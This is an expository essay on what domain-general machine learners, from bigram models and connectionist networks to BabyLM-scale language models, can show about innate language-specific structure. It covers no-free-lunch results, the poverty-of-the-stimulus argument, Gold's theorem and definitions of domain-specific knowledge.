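# Domain-general learning algorithms as evidence about innate structure

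## Why every learner needs a bias, and why language became the test case

A domain-general learning algorithm is a procedure for learning from data that is useful in many areas and not specialised for any one of them. The same algorithm might learn to recognise faces, forecast prices or tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Since the 1980s, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about what follows when such an algorithm learns part of a human language. Linguistic nativists hold that children have innate structure specific to language. Innate structure is whatever a child brings to learning that was not itself learned. Empiricists hold that general abilities, applied to what children hear, are enough. A machine that learns grammar with a domain-general algorithm seems to support the empiricists. How strongly it supports them depends partly on the fact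 that every learner, whether of language or anything else, needs a bias.

### Six rows out of eight

A device has a lamp and three switches, A, B and C. Each switch is either on (1) or off (0), so there are eight settings, written in the order A, B, C. A learner sees six of them. The lamp stays dark at 000, 001, 010 and 100, and lights at 011 and 101. The lamp could be dark or lit at each of the two unseen settings, 110 and 111, so there are four ways to complete the pattern, and each matches a rule that can be stated in one line.

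| Rule that fits all six observations | Lamp at 110 | Lamp at 111 | Score for guessing "lit, lit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two switches are on | lit | lit | 100% |
| Exactly two switches are on | lit | dark | 50% |
| C is on, with at least one of A and B | dark | lit | 50% |
| C is on, with exactly one of A and B | dark | dark | 0% |

The four scores average 50%. A learner who guesses differently gets the same scores in another order, so its average is also 50%.

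Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the count in general form. If a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions still fit the data (here 2^(8−6) = 4). At any unseen input, these functions are split equally among the possible outputs. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their errors on cases outside the training data. Roughly speaking, for any two algorithms, the first does better on as many targets as the second does. This holds even when one algorithm keeps the candidate that did best on held-out data and the other keeps the one that did worst.

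These results are called no-free-lunch theorems. They leave learning possible because they weight every conceivable function equally, whereas some functions may be more likely than others in the world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the theorems' practical relevance depends on which problems occur and how well a learner's preferences match them. But every learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. For example, someone who looks at the lamp and concludes "at least two switches" is relying on an inductive bias.

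A bias can favor some hypotheses without ruling any out. Lappin and Shieber (2007), in *Machine learning theory and practice as a source of insight*, imagine a learner estimating how many sides a die has from rolls of 2, 4, 1, 3 and 2. If the learner first treats every number of sides as equally likely, its best guess is four, the smallest number that could have produced the rolls. If it first expects about six sides, it might settle on five. With enough rolls, either learner could still conclude that a die has twenty sides.

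A learner can get some of its bias from earlier experience, but the same counting argument applies to learning across problems, since past problems do not logically constrain the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the point to evolution with a toy population of creatures, each wired to compute one function from nineteen inputs to nineteen outputs. Every day brings one input, and creatures that give the wrong output die. After three days, the survivors all agree on three inputs. If the original population was an even sample of all possible functions, the survivors still do no better than chance on day four. Selection can therefore strengthen a bias only if the starting population already had one.

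Both sides of the dispute about language accept that children have a bias in this sense. In *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2001), Laurence and Margolis, who defend nativism, quote the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's remark that even a behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Lappin and Shieber, who are more hopeful about general learning, insist that every model has a bias. They arrange models on a scale from weak bias (simple, uniform, task-general assumptions) to strong bias (detailed, task-specific ones), and it remains an open question where children fall on that scale.

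### Colorless green ideas

A famous pair of sentences shows how large an effect a small change of bias can have. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky set "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" beside its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise the first as grammatical. Chomsky argued that neither sentence, nor any part of either, was likely to have occurred in English discourse, so any statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds.

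He was right about the simplest kind of model. A bigram, or word-pair, model estimates the probability of each word given the word before it. For "ideas" after "green", it divides the number of times "green ideas" occurs in some body of text by the number of times "green" occurs. The probability of a sentence is the product of these estimates, so if the text never contains "green ideas", the whole sentence gets a probability of zero. The reversed sentence also contains pairs that never occur in the text, so it gets zero too. Using longer runs of words makes the problem worse, and counting single words can't distinguish the two sentences because they contain the same words.

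Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, changed one thing. In his model the previous word predicts a class, and the class predicts the next word:

P(next word | previous word) = Σ P(next word | class) × P(class | previous word),

with the sum running over all classes. Suppose one class comes to consist largely of plural nouns. Then "ideas" can receive some probability after "green" even though the pair is new, because other plural nouns have followed "green" or words like it. Pereira fixed the number of classes at sixteen and left the training procedure to work out from newspaper text which words belonged in which. The trained model made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal.

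The class model is more restricted than the word-pair model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a word-pair model has 100 million numbers to estimate, while a sixteen-class model has about 320,000. The class model's gain came from an extra assumption, that words fall into classes, which Lappin and Shieber remark hardly seems specific to language. People appear to do something similar. In *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) found that learners of an artificial grammar could recognise grammatical sequences whose word pairs had never occurred in training.

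The class model is useful as a counterexample, because Chomsky had concluded from the failure of one statistical learner that all of them fail. It is not a theory of English. Its result concerns a single pair of sentences, and Lappin and Shieber call models of its type completely implausible as accounts of language.

### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

The main argument for linguistic nativism has the same structure as the lamp puzzle. English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" A child who hears many such pairs might conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give the same result for short sentences but different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". Moving the main clause's auxiliary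 gives "Is the man who is tall in the room?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which no English speaker accepts.

Laurence and Margolis set out the argument in six steps, and Dupre's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Innateness and Language*, adds another about language-specificity. Applied to questions, the argument runs roughly as follows.

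1. Adult speakers of English move the auxiliary of the main clause.
2. Almost everything children hear fits the first-auxiliary rule just as well. The sentences that would decide between the rules are rare or missing.
3. The first-auxiliary rule is the simpler one, since it mentions only the order of words, whereas its rival requires the notion of a main clause.
4. A learner with nothing but general methods would therefore choose the first-auxiliary rule, or at least would not reliably avoid it.
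5. Children reliably arrive at the main-clause rule.
6. So children bring something to the task beyond general methods of learning.
7. What they bring concerns clauses and auxiliaries, which are matters of language. So children have innate structure specific to language.

Dupre separates the last two steps because step 7 needs its own support. The argument up to step 6 shows only that something innate guides the child, and an empiricist can accept that.

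Researchers have done the most counting for step 2. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate that the deciding sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, and they found 0.22% in a broader collection of text. Whether that is too little depends on the learner. At 0.22%, several million sentences would still include thousands of examples, but a child has to notice them and analyse them correctly.

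Laurence and Margolis defend steps 3 and 4 by arguing that a child must tell auxiliaries from ordinary verbs before choosing between rules. The "is" in "he is sleepy" is an ordinary verb and the "is" in "he is sleeping" is an auxiliary, though the two sentences look almost the same. Yet the psychologist Karin Stromswold examined 66,000 utterances containing auxiliaries, from fourteen children, and found none of the errors that would show they had confused the two types. Pereira replies that a learner does need a restricted set of hypotheses, but that learning theory can describe the necessary restrictions without mentioning language.

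Step 5 is a claim about the kind of mistake children make. Yang and colleagues report that in a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, accuracy on such questions was 38% for children between about three and four and a half, and 80% for those up to nearly six. But nativists stress that errors of the "who tall is" type, in Dupre's words, "are never observed".

Yang and colleagues also tested step 4 directly. They trained small neural networks on 10 to 100 million words, a range that begins near what a young child hears, and checked whether the networks assigned a higher probability to the grammatical question in each pair than to the ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 50%. The transformers, the type of network behind current language models, scored between 52% and 61% on question formation across all the training sets, and on child-oriented text they did no better with 100 million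 words than with 10 million. On rules that limit which positions in a sentence a question word can come from, the same kind of network rose from 68% to about 82%. Question formation, the textbook example, is thus still hard to learn from a child's scale of data, although GPT-5.4, a far larger commercial model, scored above 90% on every part of the test. As the word-pair model showed, a low score is evidence against only the particular learners tested, and another general learner might do better.

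### What Gold proved

Children also seem to learn what their language excludes. English speakers know that "What will Selim sell and his bike?" is ungrammatical, though presumably few heard this from a parent. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published a theorem that many readers thought turned this difficulty into a mathematical proof of nativism.

Gold's learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from one target language, in which every sentence of that language eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess after that, which Gold called identification in the limit. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences.

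In one class of very small languages, the first contains only the sentence "ha", the second contains "ha" and "ha ha", the third adds "ha ha ha", and so on. The class also includes an unlimited language containing all such sentences. An adversary who chooses the examples can defeat any learner on this class. It repeats "ha" until the learner names the first language, then mixes in "ha ha" until the learner names the second, and continues upwards. If the learner keeps revising for ever, the examples come from the unlimited language, and the learner never settles on it. If the learner stops revising, either by jumping to the unlimited language or by sticking at a smaller one, the adversary keeps presenting the current language, and the learner is wrong. No learner can learn a class with this nested structure from positive examples alone.

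*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) shows that Gold's theorem implies little about how children learn language. Under the theorem's definition of learning, a learner must succeed on every ordering of the sentences, including orderings chosen to mislead it, but can take any amount of time. Children need to learn only in normal surroundings, but they must do so within a few years, and they can end up with a language slightly different from their parents'. A class of languages can meet either standard without meeting the other. If learners need a restricted range of candidate languages, the theorem does not establish whether that restriction is innate or comes from somewhere else.

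Gold's result depends on his assumptions. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) replaces the adversary in his theorem with sentences drawn from a computable probability distribution, and proves that a learner can then, in principle, identify that distribution from positive examples alone. It does not show that a child's few years of data would be enough. Gold's theorem still matters to the debate, mostly because it shows that "learnable" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the data, the candidate languages and the standard of success.

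### Networks that learn from their errors

In the 1980s, researchers brought a new kind of learner into the debate: the connectionist network, the ancestor of today's neural networks. It consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. An input sets the activity of the first units. Each later unit multiplies the activity arriving through each connection by that connection's weight, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the total. The activity of the last units is the network's output.

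Training usually starts from random weights, so the first answers are worthless. A training program compares each answer with the correct one and computes an error, E. Backpropagation calculates how much E would change if each weight changed slightly, starting at the output and moving back through the network. The program then shifts every weight w by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error, Δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps, the network may give good answers, including to inputs that were not in its training data. When the task is to predict the next word, the text supplies the correct answers.

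Nothing in that arithmetic is specific to language, and the inputs could equally represent pixels or musical notes. In *PDP Learnability and Innate Knowledge of Language*, Kirsh (1992) questions whether a network that learned to judge grammaticality this way would prove that the data contain enough information for general methods to succeed. (PDP, short for parallel distributed processing, was another name for the connectionist approach.) He is doubtful because designers choose the architecture, the initial weights and the number of passes through the data, and learning usually fails when they choose carelessly. The network therefore has an inductive bias, like any other learner, and much of it comes from its designers.

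Large language models have made the matter pressing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, the current debate is motivated by the thought that these systems have no language-specific knowledge or biases before training, yet produce well-formed and coherent language afterwards. The question is what follows about children if such a network learns grammar.

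## What a successful machine learner can show about innateness

In debates about innateness, a successful machine learner usually serves as an existence proof, an example showing that a certain kind of learning is possible. The argument has three premises.

1. The machine acquires some competence that children acquire, such as the ability to form complex questions.
2. Its data are no richer than a child's.
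3. It has no built-in structure specific to language. (Built-in structure is everything in a machine learner that its designers fix before training, including the layout of the network and the coding of its input.)
4. So structure specific to language is not necessary for acquiring that competence from such data.

If a domain-general algorithm learns to form English questions, then it is possible to learn this without innate structure specific to language. The same algorithm may still be unable to learn the rest of English. Its success also doesn't show that children lack such structure, since they may have more than they need.

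Dupre (2021), in *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny*, describes two imaginary systems that respond to strings of letters. System E finds statistical patterns in a string and reproduces them, while system R repeats the first letter and ignores the rest. Given "aaaaaa", they produce the same output. Building E would show that pattern-finding is enough to handle this string, but not that R finds patterns. Similarly, even if a network learns to form questions by general methods, children could still do it using an inborn grammar.

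Writers who are hopeful about general learning accept that a successful machine learner does not show how people learn language. Lappin and Shieber say that machine learning experiments reveal nothing about the processes people use to acquire language, which they leave to psychology and neuroscience. The philosopher Christina Behme, who defends connectionist models against Chomsky's criticisms, grants in *Connectionist Models and the Nativist Debate* (2014) that the models do not rule out that children have a universal grammar, the language-specific innate structure that nativists propose. She thinks the purpose of the models is to give researchers a reason to look for alternatives.

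Even with this concession, the existence proof has some force against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Lappin and Shieber call this a "What else could it be?" argument, because it concludes that children must have language-specific structure on the grounds that nothing else would be enough. If something else would be enough, the argument fails, although its conclusion may still be true. Nativists would then need evidence from children themselves.

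Dupre's two systems also suggest where to look for such evidence. The string "ababab" distinguishes them, because E reproduces the alternation and R produces a row of a's. Mistakes can similarly help show whether children and networks learn in the same way. Behme describes networks that Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater trained on small artificial languages. The networks coped well with clauses added at the end of a sentence, as in "This is the dog that chased the cat that killed the rat", but their performance fell quickly when clauses were nested inside one another. People have the same difficulty. This shared weakness is some evidence of a shared mechanism, because a learner built only to get the right answers would not be expected to have it, though Behme adds that it is not proof.

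### Minimal nativism, anti-empiricism and rationalism

How much a successful network would matter also depends on which nativist claim is at stake. In *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, Ramsey and Stich (1990) found three conclusions of increasing strength in Chomsky's writings on the poverty of the stimulus. Nobody in 1990 had a network that could learn, from the speech a child hears in any human language, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as accurately as a person can. Ramsey and Stich asked how such a network would affect each conclusion.

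The weakest conclusion, minimal nativism, is that children come to language with an innate learning mechanism strongly biased towards some grammars and against others. The bias is strong in the sense that it disfavours most of the grammars that fit the data, but it need not be specific to language.

No network's success could refute minimal nativism, because networks need a bias as much as any other learner. Even if adults have trained networks in their heads and no grammar, many different networks would fit what a child hears. So if backpropagation produced a network that judged new sentences correctly, we should conclude that backpropagation, in that setting, has a strong bias. Ramsey and Stich consider the argument for minimal nativism entirely conclusive, and empiricists can accept its conclusion.

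Anti-empiricism makes the further claim that the child's biases are of a kind that no empiricist account of the mind allows. This is hard to establish by refuting empiricist theories one at a time, because an empiricist whose theory has failed can always propose another. Chomsky tries to avoid this problem by imagining a learner at least as capable as any that empiricists have described and arguing that even this learner would fail. Ramsey and Stich call this strategy the "Competent Scientist Gambit".

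The learner is a scientist who receives the sentences a child hears and has to work out the grammar behind them. She can record and analyse the data, invent hypotheses, and prefer simpler ones. She is not allowed to learn to speak the language, because she would then have her own sense of which sentences sound right, and the child has no such data at the start. Chomsky claims that she could not reliably find the grammar that the child finds. She is clever enough to think of it, but also to think of many wrong grammars that fit the data and are just as simple, and she has no way to choose between them.

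To show that this is more than hypothetical, linguists need actual pairs of grammars that are about equally simple, agree on the sentences children are likely to hear, and disagree on others. Ramsey and Stich take an example from the linguists Norbert Hornstein and David Lightfoot: "She told me three funny stories, but I didn't like the one about Max." English speakers can understand "the one" as "the story" or as "the funny story". One grammar allows both readings, while a comparably simple rival allows only "the story". It is unlikely that every child who learns English has heard evidence that decides between the two grammars.

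The imagined network would defeat this argument as it stands, because the argument compares grammars and the adult might not have one. Ramsey and Stich thought the argument could be rebuilt using pairs of networks that are equally simple, agree on common sentences and disagree on rare ones. If such pairs exist, and training reliably produces the member of each pair that matches human judgement, then the training procedure has a bias that the scientist lacks. Nobody had searched for such pairs, so they considered anti-empiricism an open question and thought a network's success would not settle it.

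Part of the disagreement is about the word "empiricist". Backpropagation resembles older rules for association and conditioning, which empiricists have long favoured, so one could call any learner that uses it an empiricist learner, even if it outperformed the scientist. Ramsey and Stich say that it matters very little which side gets to use the label.

The strongest conclusion, which they call rationalism, is that the child's biases are domain-specific, meaning that they are suited to learning language and of little or no use elsewhere. This is linguistic nativism as most people understand it, and it is the only one of these claims that depends on whether a bias is domain-specific. A completely general learner could have the biases that minimal nativism requires. It could even have biases that no scientist would recognise as simplicity or good method, and so satisfy anti-empiricism, but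 it could not satisfy rationalism. Dupre similarly argues that if children relied only on very general biases, such as a preference for regular rules, language would in a clear sense not be innate.

A successful network would remove rationalism's main support, the lack of a workable alternative, but it would not show that rationalism is false. Some networks learn only after their designers have given them a special architecture or extensive tuning for the task. If the only networks that could learn a language needed an architecture, starting weights or a learning rule useful for nothing else, they would be rationalist models. Ramsey and Stich conclude that the real challenge to rationalism would come from networks that needed no such help and could also master tasks far removed from language. If those networks also had biases beyond the scientist's, the truth about children might lie in what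 Ramsey and Stich call "the seldom explored terrain between rationalism and empiricism".

### Ninety-six questions out of a hundred

One of the simplest learners offered as an existence proof is the word-pair model, the same kind of model that could not distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from its reversal. In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, Reali and Christiansen (2005) trained one on 10,705 utterances that adults had addressed to children between 13 and 21 months old, then tested it on pairs of questions such as "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "Is the lady who there is eating?" The training text contained no questions of this form, but the model gave the grammatical version the higher probability in 96 of 100 pairs. In an earlier version of the study, *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument* (2003), a word-pair model favored the grammatical question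 95 times and a word-triple model 92 times.

This existence proof is hard to fault on data or built-in structure. The 2003 version used about 34,000 words of speech, whereas a child has heard roughly 50 million by the age of five, according to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Counting which words follow which is about as far from universal grammar as a method can get, and eight-month-old infants already notice which syllables tend to follow which. The remaining doubt is whether the model acquired the competence at all.

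Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment to find out what the model had picked up. Their version got 87 of 100 pairs right. To see how, one needs the formula that stops new word pairs from getting a probability of zero:

P(next word | previous word) = ½ × (how often the next word follows the previous one) + ½ × (how common the next word is overall).

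If a pair never occurs in the training text, the first half of the formula is zero and only the second half counts. One test item pairs "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" with "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" The two questions share most of their word pairs, but the grammatical one also has "who is", "is crying" and "crying hurt", while the ungrammatical one has "who crying", "crying is" and "is hurt". Only "who is" occurred in the training text. The probabilities of the other five pairs therefore depend only on the second word, so "is crying" and "who crying" cancel out, as do "crying hurt" and "is hurt". The grammatical question scores higher only because the formula makes "who is" about nineteen times as probable as "crying is".

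Every grammatical question in the test contained "who is" or "that is", and Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the 87 correct choices to those two word pairs. The training text had 12 instances of "who is", all from questions like "Who is in there?", and 23 of "that is", all from sentences like "That is a rose." None of them came from a relative clause (a clause that describes a noun, like "who is crying"). The model succeeded because English happens to use "who" and "that" for several purposes. Many languages, including Finnish and Hebrew, have relative pronouns that don't look like any other word.

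The researchers then changed the test in five experiments. Two kept the original type of question but removed the coincidence, the first by marking relative "who" and "that" as separate words and the second by replacing them with "the". The other three used different types of question, one of them in Dutch with a Dutch training text. A result was undecided when the model gave both versions the same probability.

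| Questions tested | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative "who" and "that" marked as separate words | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Relative "who" and "that" replaced by "the" | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions that move the main verb | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

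If a coin toss settled the undecided cases, the model would get about 60% of the wagon questions right, so the training text may contain a weak cue to the answers. It would get about 40% right in Dutch and in both experiments without the coincidence, which is worse than guessing.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that the model had learned how English forms questions, because someone who knows the rule can apply it to wagons and drums. It is a much weaker defence of nativism, and Kam and colleagues do not present it as one. They point out that a more powerful statistical learner or a richer sample of speech might succeed where the word-pair model failed, although Kam's earlier work found only modest gains from larger samples of speech to older children. They also admit that there is little evidence about when children master the full range of questions, so they are holding the model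 to a standard that nobody has properly measured in children.

Reali and Christiansen had tested a more powerful learner, a neural network, but only on the original type of question, and the words in its input were already labelled by part of speech. Kam and colleagues recommend that anyone who offers a machine as evidence about children also find out which features of the data it learned from. In this case, that required studying individual word pairs, which is far easier in a table of counts than in a network with millions of weights.

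### Language models on a child's budget

With large language models, the doubt shifts from what they have learned to how much data they learned it from. GPT-5.4 did well on Yang and colleagues' test of the constructions that nativists usually cite. But developers typically train such models on trillions of words, and a single trillion is 20,000 times what a five-year-old has heard. If a commercial model really has no language-specific structure, its success shows that a learner with that much text doesn't need any, but the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about learners with far less input.

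In 2022 the computational linguists Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman proposed that a machine's success tells us about children only if the machine has no advantage that children lack, such as more practice or cleaner data. The machine need not resemble a child in other ways. A network that learns only from text cannot see what people are talking about, and nobody answers when it gets something wrong. Learning grammar despite these handicaps would be more impressive, but the handicaps might also explain a failure, so failures are harder to interpret than successes.

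The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tries to make this kind of comparison. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for its fourth edition, lists Warstadt among the organisers. The main tracks limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. A standard test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs and is scored the same way as Yang and colleagues' test, so guessing earns 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%.

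GPT-BERT had the best result in Bazin and colleagues' review, scoring 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that it won both the 10-million-word and 100-million-word tracks in 2024, against dozens of other entries. None of the leading 2025 entries in the review beat it on this test, including the winner of that year's 10-million-word track. That model learns by filling in hidden words, and easy words are hidden less often as training goes on.

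A score of 86% is not far below an individual person's, and it suggests that the amount of text a child encounters contains most of what a general learner needs for much of ordinary grammar. Scores are much lower on the constructions central to the nativist argument. Yang and colleagues found that small networks barely beat guessing on question formation, and Bazin and colleagues report similar results from other researchers. Networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children hardly did better than chance on questions in which one question word fills two gaps, such as "Which letters did you file without reading?" When such networks had to turn statements into questions, they did not follow the main-clause rule that children learn.

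One direct test of a network's inductive biases is to train it on examples that fit two rules equally well and then check which rule it has adopted. One rule might depend on the surface of the sentence, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and the other on its structure, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries in the first BabyLM Challenge preferred the surface rule, though the winner of the 100-million-word track weakly preferred the structural one. If children rely on structure from the start, as nativists believe, these networks begin with a different bias and need more data to overcome it.

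The models also have advantages that the fair-comparison rule forbids, most obviously repetition. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the challenge's standard tracks allow ten passes through the training text and set no limit on computation. Ten passes through 10 million words make 100 million words of practice, twice what a five-year-old has heard, and the larger track allows a billion. The first two editions had no limit on passes. The organisers argued that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. They are surely right to some extent, but children do not remember every sentence word for word, and Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for such a strong assumption about memory.

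GPT-BERT and most of the other high scorers have another advantage over a human listener, who hears a sentence from beginning to end. These models learn at least partly by filling in gaps, and can use the words on both sides of each gap. The best model in the review that worked only from left to right, a version of GPT-2, scored 75% on BLiMP after 100 million words, eleven points below GPT-BERT. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that models that use both sides also won all three of its tracks, although a left-to-right model came third overall.

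It is less clear whether the training text itself gives the models an advantage. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) counts only 39% of the first challenge's text as developmentally plausible. Entrants may also choose their own text, and GPT-BERT's training mix was one third BabyLM text, one third educational web pages and one third synthetic text. Only about 10% of that mix was speech to children, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no speech to children.

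The evidence is mixed on whether edited prose is easier to learn from than the broken sentences of real conversation. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* cites similar findings for English, French and German, where speech to children did not consistently help models learn grammar. Bazin and colleagues suspect that networks and children learn in different ways, since children's surroundings should matter to an accurate model of a child. They also mention that both kinds of text may contain about the same grammatical information. Researchers disagree about how much speech to children matters even for children. Among the Tsimane, a people of lowland Bolivia, adults rarely speak directly to young children, but the children still learn the language.

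Bazin and colleagues argue that the BabyLM results do not support the claim, made by some writers, that language models refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They note that the models trained on small amounts of text do not consistently match people and do worst on the disputed constructions. They also say that the results do not show universal grammar to be necessary. Both conclusions seem right. These models come closest to an existence proof for the more common parts of grammar, where they score within a few points of people but have some unfair advantages. No machine trained on a child's data is yet competent with complex questions.

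A better model could change that at any time, and the argument would then depend on the premise about built-in structure. Kirsh doubted that premise in 1992 because designers make so many choices before training begins. BabyLM entrants choose architectures and training schedules largely for their performance on language tests. Whether a design chosen this way has structure "specific to language" depends on what the phrase means, and a design chosen for language might still be useful for many other things.

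## What makes a learner or its knowledge domain-general

"Domain-specific" usually means suited to one area and of little use elsewhere. A rule about English auxiliaries is therefore specific to language, while the ability to count is not. The choices designers make before training a network are harder to classify, because they don't refer to language even when success in learning it depends on them. Kirsh tried three definitions of domain-specific knowledge on such choices, and none settled how to classify them.

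### What extra memory and time cannot replace

Kirsh suggests that a piece of knowledge is domain-specific if no amount of extra memory or time can make up for its loss. For example, a program that lacks a method for calculating cube roots is as likely to fail on 125 as on a much longer number, and a faster computer won't help it. A program that has the method can find the cube root of 125, though a long enough number will exhaust its memory or time. Kirsh excludes rules of thumb that only speed up a search, since a program without them could still try every possible answer.

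His definition runs into trouble when he applies it to networks. Adding hidden units (the units between input and output) gives a network more memory and lets it compute more complicated functions. Extra passes through the data take more time and let the network follow small irregularities instead of a smooth overall trend. A designer who chooses the number of units and passes therefore assumes something about how complicated and how smooth the target is. But because the designer makes these assumptions by setting memory and time, they are not domain-specific by this definition.

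Kirsh thinks that is the wrong answer, and he drops the definition. Econometricians, who estimate relationships from economic data, must first choose the form of an equation, such as y = ax³ + bx² + cx + d, and they take it from economic theory. Their choice is surely knowledge about economics, and the network designer's choice is the same kind of knowledge. The designer's choice is more than a rule of thumb, because a network with too few units cannot learn some functions at all, and nobody can reliably work out the right degree of smoothness from noisy data.

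This definition also errs in the other direction. A learner with no preference among the rules for the lamp and its three switches will not develop one by thinking longer. Even a preference for simple rules, which is useful almost everywhere, would therefore count as domain-specific.

### Terms that belong to one subject

Kirsh suggests a second definition, by which knowledge is domain-specific if it explicitly refers to things peculiar to one domain. Theories of universal grammar, for example, refer to bound anaphors, which are words such as "himself" whose meaning depends on another part of the sentence. Mathematicians have a general theory of tree structures, in which items branch into smaller items, but they have no independent theory of bound anaphors, and only the study of language would give them a reason to invent one.

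By this standard, most networks start with no knowledge of language. A full description of one includes its units, weights and passes through the data, and nearly the same description could fit a vision network. One exception is the network that Reali and Christiansen trained on words already labelled by part of speech, because its input contained linguistic categories.

Kirsh accepts that explicit reference to language is enough to make knowledge language-specific, but denies that it is necessary. For example, the phrase "whatever physicists study" seems to be about people, but it refers to quarks and force fields. A description of a neural network's layers and weights might likewise refer to facts about language without seeming to.

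The terms used to describe a learner's biases also depend partly on who describes them. Kirby (2004) remarks in *Bias, innateness and domain specificity* that linguists, who infer children's biases from patterns of grammaticality, will almost inevitably describe those biases in grammatical terms, while psychologists who study sequence learning in general will describe them differently. He cites work by Morten Christiansen and Joseph Devlin in which people's ability to learn sequences predicted features of language.

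### A match with every possible language

Kirsh's remaining definition comes from a theory of universal grammar in which children are born with fixed principles and a set of switches, called parameters. Lappin and Shieber quote Chomsky as saying that one arrangement of the switches gives Swahili and another gives Japanese. The arrangements are supposed to cover every language people could speak, and no others.

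Kirsh suggests that knowledge is specific to a domain if it has a lawlike connection to the possible structures of that domain. He compares this to having the concept of a cup, which requires classifying new cups correctly as well as familiar ones. On his view, universal grammar seems so clearly to be about language because it matches the possible human languages. A chance fit with English and French would not be enough. He also notes a risk of circularity, since the match is true by definition if "human language" just means whatever universal grammar permits.

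A network could have the same kind of match. Kirsh imagines a family of networks, N0, that could learn any human language from the sentences children hear. They would go through the same stages as children, and at each stage their behaviour would fit the grammar of a possible human language. Such networks would contain as much information about language as a set of innate switches, even if their designers had described them only in terms of layers and weights.

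But real networks may not belong to this family. Backpropagation is a form of gradient descent, so it changes the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. Two copies of a network with slightly different starting weights can follow very different paths. Nothing in the procedure prevents these paths from passing through intermediate states that match no human grammar, since the direction that reduces the error fastest might lead through one.

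This suggests that networks start with less information about language than the switch theory gives to children, but it doesn't show that they start with none. To find out whether they start with any, researchers would need an agreed way of translating weights into linguistic terms. They could then translate the starting states of all the networks that succeed and look for what these have in common. Kirsh concludes that the interesting question is "not how much of language is innate, but what about language is innate".

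He expected that designers would have to build a good deal of knowledge about language into a network before it could learn a language. Large language models have since learned grammar without anyone deliberately building in such knowledge, although they learned from far more words than a child hears.

### How much bias, and what kind

Lappin and Shieber's scale from weak to strong bias mostly measures the amount of bias, but each end combines several properties, and a bias can be simple without being task-general. For example, they mention an algorithm by Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud that learns to front auxiliaries from a small set of sentences. Its only bias is that it allows for grammars with nested phrases. Lappin and Shieber say it is controversial whether this bias is specific to language, but that it would be quite weak even if it were. A bias can therefore be both weak and language-specific,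 so a nativist could be right about the kind of bias children have but exaggerate the amount.

Pearl and Sprouse (2013), in *Syntactic Islands and Learning Biases*, use a grid instead. They ask whether a bias is innate or derived from experience, and separately whether it is domain-general or domain-specific. (They also ask whether it limits the hypotheses or the way of learning, but this makes no difference to whether it belongs to universal grammar.)

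| | Domain-general | Domain-specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate** | Keeping track of how often things occur | Universal grammar |
| **Derived** | Preferring data in which several cues agree | Knowing that English verbs come before their objects |

The universal grammar hypothesis is then that children have at least one bias in the top right-hand cell. Nativists can accept the grid too. Berwick and colleagues (2011), for example, list innate domain-specific and innate domain-general factors separately. In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) complain that people often confuse "innate" with "language-specific" and "learned" with "domain-general". They think the dispute is mainly about whether the bias is specific to language.

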